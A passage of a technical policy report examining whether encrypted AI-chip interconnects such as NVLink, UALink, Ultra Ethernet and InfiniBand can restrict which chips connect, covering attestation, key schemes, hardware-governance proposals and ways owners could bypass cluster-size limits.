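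The driver in the CVM may create the NVLink keys and send them to each GPU over its existing session with that GPU. If so, whoever installs the keys would choose the peers, as on PCIe. Here that would be the customer's software, and the GPUs would not need to check one another. An owner could get around a rule in the driver by changing the driver, because Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel modules.

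Alternatively, the GPUs' firmware could run a key exchange directly, with each GPU checking that the other's certificate leads back to Nvidia. This would be a much better starting point for a restriction, because the firmware would already have a step where it could refuse a connection, and the owner cannot load firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. But this check would accept every genuine Nvidia GPU until someone added a rule about which ones to allow.

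The open driver code and Nvidia's patents are the obvious places to look for an answer. The driver code should contain the step if the driver hands out the keys, but it may reveal little if the firmware does, because the firmware is closed. The 44 keys that Gu and colleagues list don't show which one does it on Blackwell, since they studied an H100 with drivers older than version 590. They also cite a patent granted to Nvidia in February 2025, *Implementing trusted executing environments across multiple processor devices*, whose title fits the problem closely, but they warn that Nvidia's patents use abstract language meant to cover many designs. A patent alone would therefore not establish which design the company built.

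### The host chooses from a list of 15 groups

More is public about how GPUs are grouped. Fabric Manager, Nvidia software that runs on the host, programs the NVSwitch chips to divide GPUs into partitions, which are groups that can exchange data over NVLink. On a B300 server with eight GPUs and two NVSwitch chips, Yin and Wang found that Fabric Manager offered 15 partitions, out of 255 possible groups of GPUs.

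| GPUs in the partition | Partitions on the list | Possible groups of this size | What Yin and Wang tested on the B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | Speed tests, with NVLink turned off |
| 2 | 4 | 28 | Copying data between the two GPUs, and two customers at once |
| 4 | 2 | 70 | Startup, attestation and connections, but no GPU programs |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | Connections only |

The host activates a partition before it starts the customer's CVM, which takes 10 to 20 seconds, and then assigns the partition's GPUs to that CVM. In the two-GPU test, the driver inside the CVM reported that NVLink encryption was on, and each GPU could reach the other's memory.

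Yin and Wang then ran two CVMs at once, each with its own pair of GPUs. Inside each CVM, only its own two GPUs were visible, and the network cards that the host uses to manage the switches were not. In an earlier round, they had started two CVMs with four GPUs each, and all the GPUs passed attestation. Running separate CVMs on one server is an advance on Protected PCIe, which could not divide the server between customers.

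These results show that the partitions work when the host behaves honestly. Yin and Wang report no attempt to break the separation by misprogramming the switches. A bug in Fabric Manager stopped them from running programs across all eight GPUs, and in partitions of two or four they did not test the standard library for combining results across GPUs. They did not measure how much NVLink encryption slows the link. Supermicro lent them the server for a limited time, and most of the B300 figures come from single runs.

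Not every Nvidia product lets customers use the smaller partitions. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which lists platforms for confidential containers (packaged applications, each in its own protected virtual machine), says that all the GPUs on a host must be assigned to one virtual machine. It includes the B200 but not the B300. Yin and Wang say that Nvidia documents all four partition sizes as supported, so this limit probably comes from the container software rather than the GPUs.

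The host picks which of the 15 partitions to activate, and one of them contains every GPU in the server, so the list only loosely resembles a rule that allows a fixed set of peers. The host can also change this choice later. NVIDIA's driver release notes from January 2026 describe two settings for NVLink partitions. Under the default, a GPU needs a reset when it moves to another partition. The other setting, called trusted mode, lets GPUs move between partitions, apparently without the reset. Neither description mentions needing permission from anyone other than the host.

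### The customer cannot verify the switches

Yin and Wang's most important finding for restricting peers is that a customer with a Blackwell partition cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager set up the partition, how the host configured it, or what routing tables it wrote into the switches. Those tables decide where NVLink traffic can go. The customer can verify that the CVM is genuine, that each GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, and that the NVLink connections look healthy from inside the CVM.

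How much this could harm a customer depends on the missing details about keys. Suppose a dishonest host reprograms the switches so that data from the customer's GPU 0 also reaches GPU 5, which belongs to someone else. If only the customer's own GPUs have the key, GPU 5 can't read the data, and the worst result for the customer is a loss of service. But if GPUs set up keys with whichever GPUs Fabric Manager has put in their partition, the host might be able to add GPU 5 to the partition and get it a working key. The customer might or might not notice the extra GPU among the connections visible to the CVM.

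A regulator could likewise collect a signed report from every GPU in a building and still have no signed evidence of how the switches connected them. Eight GPUs in four separate pairs could produce the same eight reports as eight GPUs in one group. The CVM can detect its own NVLink connections, but an owner who controls the CVM also controls what it sends to the regulator.

Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can attest to its own software, and having it sign the routing tables. Later, the switches might also go through something like TDISP. Nvidia has already done part of this on Hopper, where Protected PCIe attests the switches, but only for a server with a single customer.

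### Vera Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack

NVLink encryption in a B200 or B300 server covers at most eight GPUs. Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack that connects 72 Rubin GPUs over NVLink. Nvidia's product page describes the GPUs, the rack's 36 CPUs and the links between them as a "unified security domain". According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every bus, including all NVLink connections.

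Nvidia announced the feature in January 2026, with systems due from its partners in the second half of the year (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). In July, Roach described seeing one of the racks run OpenAI workloads in Nvidia's own laboratory (*Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, 2026). Nvidia's product page now includes Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing, but the company's list for confidential containers omits it. Nvidia therefore presents rack-scale protection as a supported feature, but working hardware and a product page are weaker evidence than an outside test like the one Yin and Wang ran on the B300.

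Restricting which chips may connect could be more useful in a larger domain, because one NVLink rule could then cover 72 GPUs. But the product page does not explain how the GPUs in a rack agree on keys or whether any of them can refuse to connect to another. "Domain" may mean only that everything in the rack protects the same customer's data.

Nvidia is also giving AI developers more control over the machines they rent. On 21 October 2026 it announced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading AI models use dedicated servers at outside cloud companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Nvidia's page says these developers operate and verify the environment themselves, and that the cloud company is outside the trusted boundary. This makes sense for protecting model weights from the cloud company's staff, but it would leave more of the checking to the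 developers that a limit on cluster size would most likely bind.

### Who decides which GPUs connect

On a rented Blackwell server, the host selects a partition of GPUs, and the customer's software can reject any GPU that fails attestation. The GPUs in the partition then encrypt the data they exchange with each other. Nvidia's white paper and operations guide describe no setting that makes a GPU refuse a genuine peer in the same partition, and no way for an outside authority to give a GPU a list of permitted peers.

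An owner who runs its own server makes both decisions. If a permit allows the owner of a B300 server to connect only four of its eight GPUs, the owner can have Fabric Manager activate the eight-GPU partition instead, and every GPU in it will still pass attestation.

The owner can also turn confidential mode off. Gu and colleagues report that a memory chip attached to the GPU can store this setting, and that a change takes effect at the next reset. A remote verifier might notice the change, but the GPUs would keep exchanging data over NVLink without encryption.

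## Can other AI interconnects limit which devices join?

Several other interconnects can keep a device out of a group, but each lets the cluster's operator choose the members. Ultra Ethernet, a standard for networks between servers, comes closest to having a list of permitted peers. Devices in a group can share a secret key, and a device without it can't read the group's traffic or send anything the group will accept. The operator could still give the key to every device in the building, or leave the encryption off.

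### UALink lets the operator group chips and the customer encrypt

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink that AMD, Intel, Google and other companies developed together. It uses switches to connect up to 1,024 AI chips into a group called a pod. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes two features that affect which chips can communicate.

The operator can split a pod into virtual pods by dividing each switch's ports into separate groups. A switch won't forward data from one group to another, so a chip can reach only other chips in its virtual pod. This separation needs no keys and depends entirely on the switches' settings.

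The other feature, UALinkSec, encrypts requests and replies end to end between chips. It protects the customer's data from the operator, from other customers on the same pod and from anyone who attaches a probe. The customer's protected environment, such as a CVM, configures the encryption. An owner training its own models would control both the groups and the encryption.

*Securing UALink* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026), which introduces a UALinkSec design that Synopsys sells to chipmakers, describes encryption as mandatory and authentication as optional. Authentication here means adding a tag to the data, not checking the other chip's certificate. Encryption is probably mandatory only once someone has turned UALinkSec on, since Kalyanasundharam describes what it provides "when enabled".

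Even without tags, a chip with the wrong key would decrypt the data into nonsense, making an unapproved connection useless. But there must be a way to decide which chips get matching keys. In the Synopsys design, each chip generates a root key from tiny physical differences in its silicon, and a security module on the chip derives other keys from it. Since each chip's root key is unique, two chips would still need a key exchange or a third party to get the same link key.

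UALink's developers first treated security as out of scope and added it in later drafts. Version 2.0 of the specification came out in April 2026, according to Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026), but *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects* reports that products using version 1 had not yet reached the market. Version 2.0 lets the network do some of the arithmetic on data passing through it. As with NVSwitch, end-to-end encryption may rule this out.

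### InfiniBand's partition keys are labels

InfiniBand connects the servers in many AI clusters, and it lets operators divide a network into partitions. Each packet's header carries a partition key, which is a 16-bit number marking membership, not a cryptographic key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the other bit records whether the sender is a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, but limited members can communicate only with full members. For example, a storage server might be a full member and its customers limited members, so that the customers can all reach the storage but not each other.

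A program called the subnet manager writes a table of permitted partition keys into each port, and the port drops packets whose key isn't in its table. This works well against customers who can't change the tables. However, packets carry the key unencrypted, so anyone with a probe can read it, and a packet with the right key shows only that someone configured the sender to use it.

The bigger problem for a restriction is that the cluster's owner runs the subnet manager. If a permit allowed 1,024 GPUs in one partition, the owner could add another GPU by editing the settings, and the network would still work normally.

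### How a device joins an Ultra Ethernet domain

Ultra Ethernet serves much the same purpose as InfiniBand but uses Ethernet equipment. It has its own labels, called job numbers. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* explains that each endpoint (the part of a network card that sends and receives this traffic) belongs to one job and can interact only with endpoints in the same job.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) also defines an optional security layer that encrypts traffic from one endpoint to another. The layer has changed little since version 1.0 of the specification in June 2025. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list only one change to it, a clarification about how cards mask a value used in encryption. Chipmakers can already buy designs for the layer from Rambus that run at up to 1.6 terabits per second.

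The layer has to work for very large clusters. The 4,096-server cluster in NVIDIA's performance projections would have 32,768 network cards if it used Ultra Ethernet with eight cards per server. If every pair of cards had its own key, each card would need to store 32,767 keys, and the cluster would need about 537 million distinct keys.

The consortium avoids this by grouping endpoints into secure domains. All the members of a domain share one key, so a card has to store only that key and, during a changeover, its replacement. Software called the secure domain management entity, or domain manager for short, decides who belongs. A card joins as follows:

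1. The domain manager admits the card and gives it an identifier that is unique within the domain. The card's IP address can serve as the identifier.
2. The manager sends the card the domain's number, its key and the encryption settings.
3. The card stores the key in a trusted part of its hardware, out of reach of ordinary programs.
4. Once the manager has made sure that every member has current settings, the card can send and receive.

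The consortium leaves the most important part of restricting peers outside the standard, namely attestation, authentication of each endpoint and key distribution. One vendor's manager could comply with the standard while requiring a certificate and signed firmware measurements, perhaps using SPDM, and another's could comply while admitting any card whose address an administrator had typed into a list.

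The standard doesn't require members to check each other's certificates either. The receiver accepts a correctly encrypted packet because it shows that the sender has the domain key.

### How members derive their traffic keys

Cards can encrypt traffic with the domain key directly. In an alternative called cluster mode, they use it to calculate a separate key for each sender:

$$K_{\text{sender}} = \mathrm{KDF}(K_{\text{domain}},\ \text{U1},\ \text{epoch} \,\|\, \text{rekey} \,\|\, \text{sender})$$

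KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that produces a new key from an old one and some labels. "U1" is a fixed label for this mode, and ‖ joins values end to end. The epoch is a number that the domain manager increases when, for example, a card has restarted and might otherwise repeat a counter value. The rekey value comes from the sender's packet counter, so the key changes as the card sends more packets. The last value is the sender's identifier.

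By default, the function runs an AES-based calculation three times, producing 128 bits each time. Two of the results form the 256-bit traffic key. The third masks the counter value that goes into AES-GCM.

Suppose card 0 sends a packet to card 5. Card 0 derives its sending key, encrypts the packet, and leaves the domain number, epoch and counter readable. Card 5 looks up the domain key and repeats the calculation with card 0's identifier, so it gets the same key without negotiating with card 0.

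A card outside the domain could read those header fields but couldn't calculate the key. If it sent a packet of its own, the tag would be wrong and card 5 would have to drop the packet. The receiving card can therefore refuse outsiders without relying on the switches. However, this could allow sabotage, because a card that receives too many bad packets must drop all traffic in that domain.

The shared key lets every member derive every other member's traffic key, so someone who controlled card 7's trusted hardware could forge packets from card 0. Someone who extracted the domain key could use it in any number of unapproved devices.

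The standard has a client-server mode that reduces this risk. The server keeps the group key and each client receives only its own key, so clients can't read one another's traffic. This mode suits a service with a central server. But large training runs need many GPUs to exchange data with one another, so they would probably use a shared domain key.

### Removing a member, and getting around the domain

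The domain manager can remove a card by creating a new domain without it or by giving the other cards a new key. After a key change, the remaining cards accept both keys for a short time and then drop anything that uses the old one. The removed card must not be able to work out the new key. The standard allows the manager to send instructions for deriving the new key, and if those start from the old key, the removed card may be able to derive it too.

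Cards that use the domain key directly also need new keys regularly, because AES-GCM becomes less secure as a key encrypts more packets. The consortium's discussions put the limit between $2^{27}$ and $2^{34.5}$ packets per key, depending on the security assumptions. A card sending 4-kilobyte packets at 50 GB/s would reach the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper limit in about 33 minutes. A manager could therefore stop a card fairly quickly by withholding its next key. In cluster mode, however, the card can derive its own fresh keys, and its 48-bit packet counter would last about nine months at that speed.

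An owner who wanted to exceed a limit would have easier options than stealing a key:

- **Admit every card.** The owner normally runs the domain manager, which may be part of the software that launches jobs.
- **Leave encryption off.** Cards must support protected and unprotected services at the same time, and must let other network traffic through.
- **Change the driver.** The standard assumes that nobody has compromised the privileged software that assigns jobs and security settings, which includes part of the operating system's driver. An owner controls that software.
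- **Put more GPUs behind an approved card.** The protection ends at the network card, and the standard doesn't cover the connection from there to the GPU.

If an authority ran the domain manager, the owner could no longer admit every card, but the other three options would remain. They require changes to the cards and GPUs themselves.

### Google, AMD and Huawei

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and the links that join them. In its TPU v4 system, optical switches use tiny mirrors to steer light between blocks of 64 chips. If the mirrors leave no path between two groups of chips, the groups can't exchange data over these links, whatever software they run. This separates customers well without any cryptographic keys. But Google controls the mirrors, so they don't limit how many chips Google itself can connect.

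AMD designed its Helios rack to join 72 GPUs by carrying UALink's protocol over Ethernet. Using this protocol doesn't guarantee that the GPUs encrypt their traffic, because someone has to enable UALinkSec. AMD's customers would also need a rule about which GPUs should receive keys.

Huawei's UnifiedBus link lets AI chips, CPUs, memory and storage exchange data directly, without going through a CPU, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). A rule in the CPU's software could therefore miss this traffic, so the chips or switches would have to enforce the rule.

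In *Who defines AI interconnects next?*, Li reports that Huawei planned to open UnifiedBus 2.0 to industry partners. Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) is licensed for anyone to copy and adapt. Open documents help outsiders check a design for flaws, but they also help other companies build compatible devices. A restriction on an open link therefore has to rely on keys rather than on the difficulty of copying the protocol.

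### NVLink Fusion restricts by license

Nvidia uses contracts to control part of NVLink's membership. NVLink Fusion, which it announced in May 2025, lets other companies build the link into their own chips. At launch, Nvidia offered two combinations: another company's CPU with Nvidia's GPUs, or another company's AI chip with Nvidia's CPUs. Both included at least one Nvidia processor.

This kind of license limits who can design a chip that uses NVLink, but not how many finished chips an owner connects. It also doesn't show whether the hardware enforces the contract. Nvidia could make its switches require a certificate from every device, which would block an unlicensed chip even if its maker had copied the protocol perfectly. Without that check, the maker would still have to reproduce a proprietary link and get NVSwitch chips from Nvidia.

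Those obstacles are serious for a rival chipmaker, but they would not stop the owner with a permit for eight GPUs from adding a ninth, because the ninth is a genuine Nvidia GPU with NVLink built in.

### Who chooses the members

An owner that runs its own cluster and trains its own models would fill every role in the last column of this table except Nvidia's.

| Interconnect | Encryption | What a device needs to take part | Who chooses the members |
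|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe and CXL | Optional, through IDE | A certificate, if the host or customer checks it | Host software and the customer's CVM |
| NVLink on Blackwell | In confidential mode | A place in the partition and, for the customer's approval, valid attestation | The host, through Fabric Manager |
| UALink | Optional, through UALinkSec | A port in the right switch group and, with encryption on, a matching key | The operator sets the groups, and the customer configures encryption |
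| Ultra Ethernet | Optional, through secure domains | The domain key, for protected traffic | Whoever runs the domain manager |
| InfiniBand partitions | None from partition keys | A matching partition number | Whoever runs the subnet manager |
| NVLink Fusion | Not determined by the license | A chip design that Nvidia has licensed | Nvidia approves designs, and the operator picks individual chips |

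## What would have to change for an encrypted link to refuse unauthorized peers?

On every link described so far, whoever runs the machines decides which chips may connect. Blackwell GPUs already have much of the cryptographic hardware needed to take that decision away from an owner. But Nvidia has not published a way for an outside authority to restrict which chips these GPUs may connect to, and owners can still run the GPUs with encryption turned off.

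### Fixed sets, controlled keys and adjustable caps

Kulp and colleagues (2024), in the RAND working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, proposed limiting a chip's fast links to a fixed set of chips named in advance, called a pod. Its traffic to anything outside the pod would be slow. The paper looked for ways to exempt chips from US export controls if they had suitable restrictions built in. Under a similar proposal on rebuilding.tech, exporters could ship more chips to less trusted countries if the chips earned a "High Security" certification. The proposal gives examples of hardware-enabled mechanisms that could meet the certification's security goals.

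In the fixed set that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip leaves assembly permitted to connect only to other chips in its own pod. The chips then check for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find any.

A fixed set also needs a speed limit for traffic leaving the pod. Ansari traces one figure, less than 1 GB/s, to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls. A B200's NVLink speed is about 900 times 1 GB/s. Whether the limit is slow enough depends on whether it applies to the whole pod or to each chip. The gradient for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is 2,000 GB. Sending it to another pod would take 33 minutes if the whole pod shared 1 GB/s, but about two seconds if each of 1,024 chips had its own 1 GB/s and sent a slice. Ansari found no quantitative analysis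 of which limits would prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate high-performance computing.

Encrypted interconnect relies on keys instead. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor that encrypts everything leaving the chip. The secure processor could limit a training run to certain GPUs by letting only those GPUs decrypt the data. An extra GPU might still be wired in, but it couldn't use the data it received.

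Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, turn this into a protocol for forming a cluster:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. The secure processor on each device works out whom it needs to send to.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission and for those devices' public keys. In a decentralized version, it looks up the public keys in a local table and asks nobody.
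4. It picks a random session key for everything it sends.
5. It encrypts that session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can also check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the session key into their encryption hardware and start receiving.

An encrypted link restricts which chips may connect only if the chip checks with an authority. Checking a local table, which the manufacturer would normally supply, shows that a device is genuine but not that anyone has approved the connection.

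O'Gara and colleagues add an adjustable limit on how many chips may connect. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of its peers before exchanging data. It also stores the limit, which only a trusted party such as a regulator can change. The chip rereads the limit from time to time and closes links if it has fallen. This is more flexible than a fixed set of chips, but any mechanism for changing the limit remotely also gives attackers a target. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether an adjustable limit could withstand even a moderately resourced attacker.

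Ansari rates restrictions built into the chips as "speculative", the lowest of four grades, meaning they have no clear route to a working design. It rates external limits on cluster size as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. The speculative grade seems fair for a complete system that could resist its owner, but it may be too low for some of the components. For example, Ansari says confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support several GPUs at once, but Blackwell now supports this.

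### How a link could check a membership credential

These proposals could be combined into a design that works without contacting an authority each time a job starts. For example, suppose the owner with a permit for eight chips wants to add a ninth. The authority has registered the eight chips as group 17. GPU A is in that group, and GPU B is the ninth chip.

1. **Identity key.** A and B each have a private key from manufacture and a certificate that leads back to Nvidia.
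2. **Membership credential.** The authority signs a record containing A's public key, the group number, a version number and an expiry date. The owner can deliver it by any route, because nobody can alter it without breaking the signature and no other chip has the matching private key. For a fixed set, the record would also contain a hash of the full list of members.
3. **Mutual check.** When the link starts, A and B exchange certificates, credentials, fresh random numbers and Diffie-Hellman values. Each checks that the other's credential is genuine, current and for its own group. Each then signs a record of the whole exchange to prove that it has the private key named in its credential.
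4. **Session key.** If both checks pass, the chips derive a key from the Diffie-Hellman result and from who they are:

$$K_{AB} = \mathrm{KDF}(g^{ab} \bmod p,\ \mathrm{ID}_A,\ \mathrm{ID}_B,\ \text{group},\ r_A,\ r_B)$$

5. **Open, close or slow.** The link carries full-speed traffic only under this key. If a check fails, the link stays closed or drops to a very low speed.
6. **Renewal and expiry.** The owner loads a new credential before the old one runs out. Otherwise A closes its fast links.

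In the formula, KDF is the one-way function that derives keys, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two random numbers. B fails the mutual check because it has no credential for group 17. Copying A's credential would not help, since B cannot sign with A's private key. Including both identities in the key derivation also prevents a mix-up in which A finishes the exchange with GPU C recorded as its peer, while C has recorded GPU D. A and C would derive different keys and be unable to decrypt each other's messages.

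The credential has to expire because the owner controls what reaches the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that an owner could block a message telling the chip to stop, so the only reliable way to disable the chip is to refuse to renew its license. CNAS (2024) notes that some commercial hardware already uses periodically renewed license keys.

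The 2024 interim report gives three months as an example of a renewal period, which would let an owner ignore a rule change for up to that long. Renewing every week would shorten that gap but give operators more work, and a late renewal could interrupt a training run. Letting a chip with an expired credential keep working alone or in a very small group would make a late renewal less disruptive. Who signs the credentials, and what happens if that party loses its key, is a separate problem.

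### What firmware could do and what needs a new chip

Petrie and Aarne say that Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small processors on each GPU, separate from its main arithmetic units. Some of these run the GPU's system firmware and can access everything in the chip, including its memory controllers. New firmware on those processors could carry out much of the check. Nvidia has published too little about NVLink to confirm every row of this table, so several entries are inferences.

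| Step | Status on Blackwell | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Exists | Nothing |
| Membership credential | Needs firmware | A credential format, the authority's public key, and a protected record of the newest version the chip has accepted |
| Mutual check | Needs firmware | A rule for accepting peers. SPDM has an optional mutual check on PCIe, but Nvidia does not say whether GPUs check each other over NVLink |
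| Session key | Encryption hardware exists, key exchange probably needs firmware | A key exchange inside the GPUs, if the driver currently hands out NVLink keys |
| Close or slow the link | Closing probably needs firmware, slowing may need new silicon | A traffic meter that the owner cannot reset, if slow traffic is allowed |
| Renewal and expiry | May need new silicon | A clock that the owner cannot set or stop |

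Enforcing a credential's expiry date requires a clock that the chip's owner can't manipulate, which is hard to provide. A chip that takes the date from the host would accept an expired credential if the owner set the date back. The chip could instead count its own running time, but according to the interim report, an owner could then save up permitted hours by leaving chips idle. The count also has to survive a power cut, or the owner could restart it by unplugging the server. A battery-backed clock inside the protected part of the chip would solve this, but it would require a hardware change, not just a firmware update.

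Hardware without link encryption, such as Hopper's NVLink, also needs new silicon for the session key. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such changes to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work in earnest.

### The owner can currently turn the protection off

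These changes won't work if the chip can also run without the check. Today, the operator of a Blackwell server can turn confidential mode off at the next reset, and the GPUs will still exchange data at full speed. This makes sense for a product that customers choose to use, since a bank renting GPUs wants the protection on, while someone running a physics simulation may prefer the speed.

A peer restriction would have to reverse the default, so that the fast links start closed in every mode and open only after a successful membership check. The check would also have to be in firmware or hardware, not in the driver or the customer's software. Petrie and Aarne make the same point about confidential computing in general: software in a protected environment can prove what someone ran on a chip, but it cannot stop the owner from running something else.

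Owners could also evade the restriction by installing older firmware. A release from before the restriction has a valid Nvidia signature, so a chip that checked only the signature would accept it. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in secure memory and refusing anything older. But the minimum goes up only after the owner installs the new firmware once, and the owner of a chip already in use has good reason not to. A firmware change would therefore mainly restrict chips shipped with it. Nvidia could perhaps withhold new features from older chips until their owners updated them, though a cluster that already trains models well can do without new features for a long time.

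### How many keys a group needs

Suppose a permit allows 1,024 chips and every chip may need to exchange data with every other. With a separate key for each pair, the group needs

$$\frac{1{,}024 \times 1{,}023}{2} = 523{,}776$$

keys. Each chip needs only its own 1,023, which at 32 bytes each come to 32,736 bytes, or about 33 kilobytes. That is tiny next to a B200's 180 GB of memory, but the keys have to sit in protected memory that the encryption hardware can reach at full link speed. For 32,768 chips, each would need about a megabyte.

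Setting up the keys also takes time. If a chip's security processor needed 10 milliseconds for each key exchange, 1,023 exchanges would take about 10 seconds. That is acceptable at the start of a training run that lasts weeks. Many pairs of chips also never send data to each other directly, so they could skip the key exchange.

| Scheme for 1,024 chips | Different keys in the group | Keys on each chip | What someone gains by extracting one chip's link keys |
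|---|---|---|---|
| One key per pair | 523,776 | 1,023 | That chip's own traffic, and the ability to pose as it |
| One key per sender | 1,024 | Up to 1,024 | Traffic from every sender whose key the chip holds, and the ability to pose as those senders |
| One key for the group | 1 | 1 | All the group's traffic, and entry for any number of outside devices |

A single group key is the easiest to manage, but its theft does the most damage. If each pair of chips in a 1,024-chip system has its own key, the keys stolen from one chip expose 1,023 of the 523,776 pairs, about 0.2%. A stolen group key exposes every pair. When the goal is to restrict which chips may connect, an attacker's ability to add devices matters more than the ability to read traffic. A stolen group key, like a stolen Ultra Ethernet domain key, could work in any number of unapproved chips.

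Petrie and Aarne choose one key per sender because AI chips often send the same data to many others. The sender encrypts the data once and every recipient can read it, which allows the multicast that pairwise keys rule out. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a compromised device could use the keys it has received to read or forge other senders' traffic. As a partial remedy, each sender could occasionally use its private identity key to sign a summary of what it has sent. This would expose forgeries after the fact but would not prevent eavesdropping.

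A shared key is safer if it changes whenever the group's membership does. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, suggests continuous group key agreement for authenticating messages between the chips' compliance processors. In these protocols, as in secure group messaging, the remaining members agree on a new key that a removed member cannot work out. Changing the key limits how long a stolen one is useful, but a chip that is still a legitimate member gets each new key, and so does anyone who can keep extracting keys from it.

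### Why a limit on neighbors does not limit the cluster

O'Gara and colleagues say the adjustable cap is meant to limit the total number of connected chips or the bandwidth between them. But the mechanism they describe would limit how many chips each chip can communicate with, which is a very different limit.

In a three-dimensional torus, chips sit at the points of a grid, and each connects to the next chip in both directions along three axes. Links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side, so every chip has six direct neighbors. Google arranges its TPUs in grids of this kind. The number of neighbors is the same in a 4 × 4 × 4 torus of 64 chips, a 16 × 16 × 16 torus of 4,096, and a 32 × 32 × 32 torus of 32,768, so a chip cannot determine the size of the torus by counting its neighbors.

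Counting the final recipients of data as well as direct neighbors does not solve the problem either. Chips can average their gradients in a ring, where each chip adds its own numbers to what it received from the chip behind it and passes the sum to the chip ahead. After the totals have gone around, every chip has the result but has communicated with only two others, and the ring can be any length.

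The group number in the credential solves this without requiring the chips to count anything. Chip A accepts only peers from group 17, those peers do the same, and so on through the network. If the authority signs no more than 1,024 valid credentials for the group, no more than 1,024 chips can join, however they are wired. Each chip must also belong to only one group at a time, because a chip with two memberships could pass data between them. The version number helps enforce this, because a chip that accepts a newer credential discards the old one and never accepts it again.

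The interim report has the chips do more of the checking themselves. By default they would communicate only slowly. To form a cluster, a user would give the chips a list of its members, and the chips would confirm with one another that they all had the same list. They would then add up the computing power of every chip on the list and refuse to form the cluster if the total was above a limit. Adding up computing power avoids treating a new chip as equal to one that is several years old. The report suggests two ways to set the limit. It could be low enough that even many such clusters together could not manage a training run considered dangerous. Or it could match what people can already build from unrestricted chips, since a tighter limit would achieve little.

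The interim report also proposes averaging the speed limit for traffic leaving the cluster over several days, so that users could load their data quickly and then work in isolation. An average of 1 GB/s over three days allows about 259 terabytes, and a user could send all of it in one burst. Backups would be exempt if only the same cluster could decrypt them.

### Checking a peer on the far side of a switch

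In a DGX B200, all of GPU A's NVLink connections end at NVSwitch chips, so checking only the device at the other end of the link would identify a switch rather than the GPU beyond it.

A and B could get around this by running the mutual check through the switch and encrypting their traffic end to end. This suits a restriction well, because only the GPUs need to be trustworthy. An owner who reprogrammed the switch could send A's data to the wrong GPU, but that GPU could not decrypt it. However, the switch could no longer add up partial results as they pass through.

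To keep that function, Petrie and Aarne would make each switch a member of the cluster, with its own identity key and secure processor. The switch would decrypt incoming data, do the arithmetic, and encrypt the result for the next device. A would then check the switch, and the switch would check B. This gives the owner another device to attack, one that can read everything it receives. A compromised GPU exposes at least its own traffic, but a compromised switch exposes traffic from every GPU whose data it adds up, and it could admit outsiders on their behalf.

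The switches also cannot enforce the restriction alone. O'Gara and colleagues note that switches and network cards receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, while a host CPU has information about its own server's connections but may have none about the wider network. A switch with eight approved GPUs on its ports cannot detect whether those GPUs also connect to another thousand through their network cards.

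The network card is the obvious place to check connections between servers. Petrie and Aarne favor replacing it with one that contains the secure processor, because the card sits on the path between servers, often has encryption hardware already, and can come from a different manufacturer than the GPU. A new card could also reach existing servers faster than a new GPU design. But it would control only the traffic that goes through it, so NVLink would still need its own check. Large cloud companies also have their own systems for configuring networks, which would be costly to replace. O'Gara and colleagues also worry that restrictions in networking equipment could interfere with non-AI work.

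### Replacing chips that fail

O'Gara and colleagues write that AI chips in large clusters fail at a non-negligible rate and that replacing them is a particular problem for fixed sets. If 5% of chips failed each year, for example, a group of 1,024 would need about 51 replacements a year, or one a week, and a cluster of 32,768 would need four or five a day.

In a strict fixed set, every chip stores the same list of members. To replace one chip, the authority has to sign a new list, and the owner has to load it into the replacement and the other 1,023 chips. With group numbers, only the replacement needs a new credential. The other chips accept it the first time they connect to it, after setting up new session keys.

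The chip being replaced is the more awkward problem. A broken chip may not be able to sign a statement that it is retiring, so the authority has only the owner's word that it is broken. An owner who lied would get a new credential and keep the old chip running until its credential expired. At a 5% annual failure rate and with three-month credentials, an owner could claim about 13 failures each quarter without arousing suspicion. The group would then have up to 13 extra chips, or 1.3% over the limit, which is small enough to tolerate in most cases. To reduce this excess, the authority could require owners to hand in failed chips, or it could shorten the credentials to a week, which would cut the excess to about one chip.

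Another option is to include spares from the start and never replace anything. Petrie and Aarne consider this for sealed enclosures that hold many chips, and they expect it to work better where chips connect through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where one dead chip disrupts the routes around it. But spares also enlarge the set of chips that may connect to each other. With 51 spares in a set meant for 1,024 chips, the owner could use all 1,075 at once unless something prevented it.

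### Proving which chips are connected

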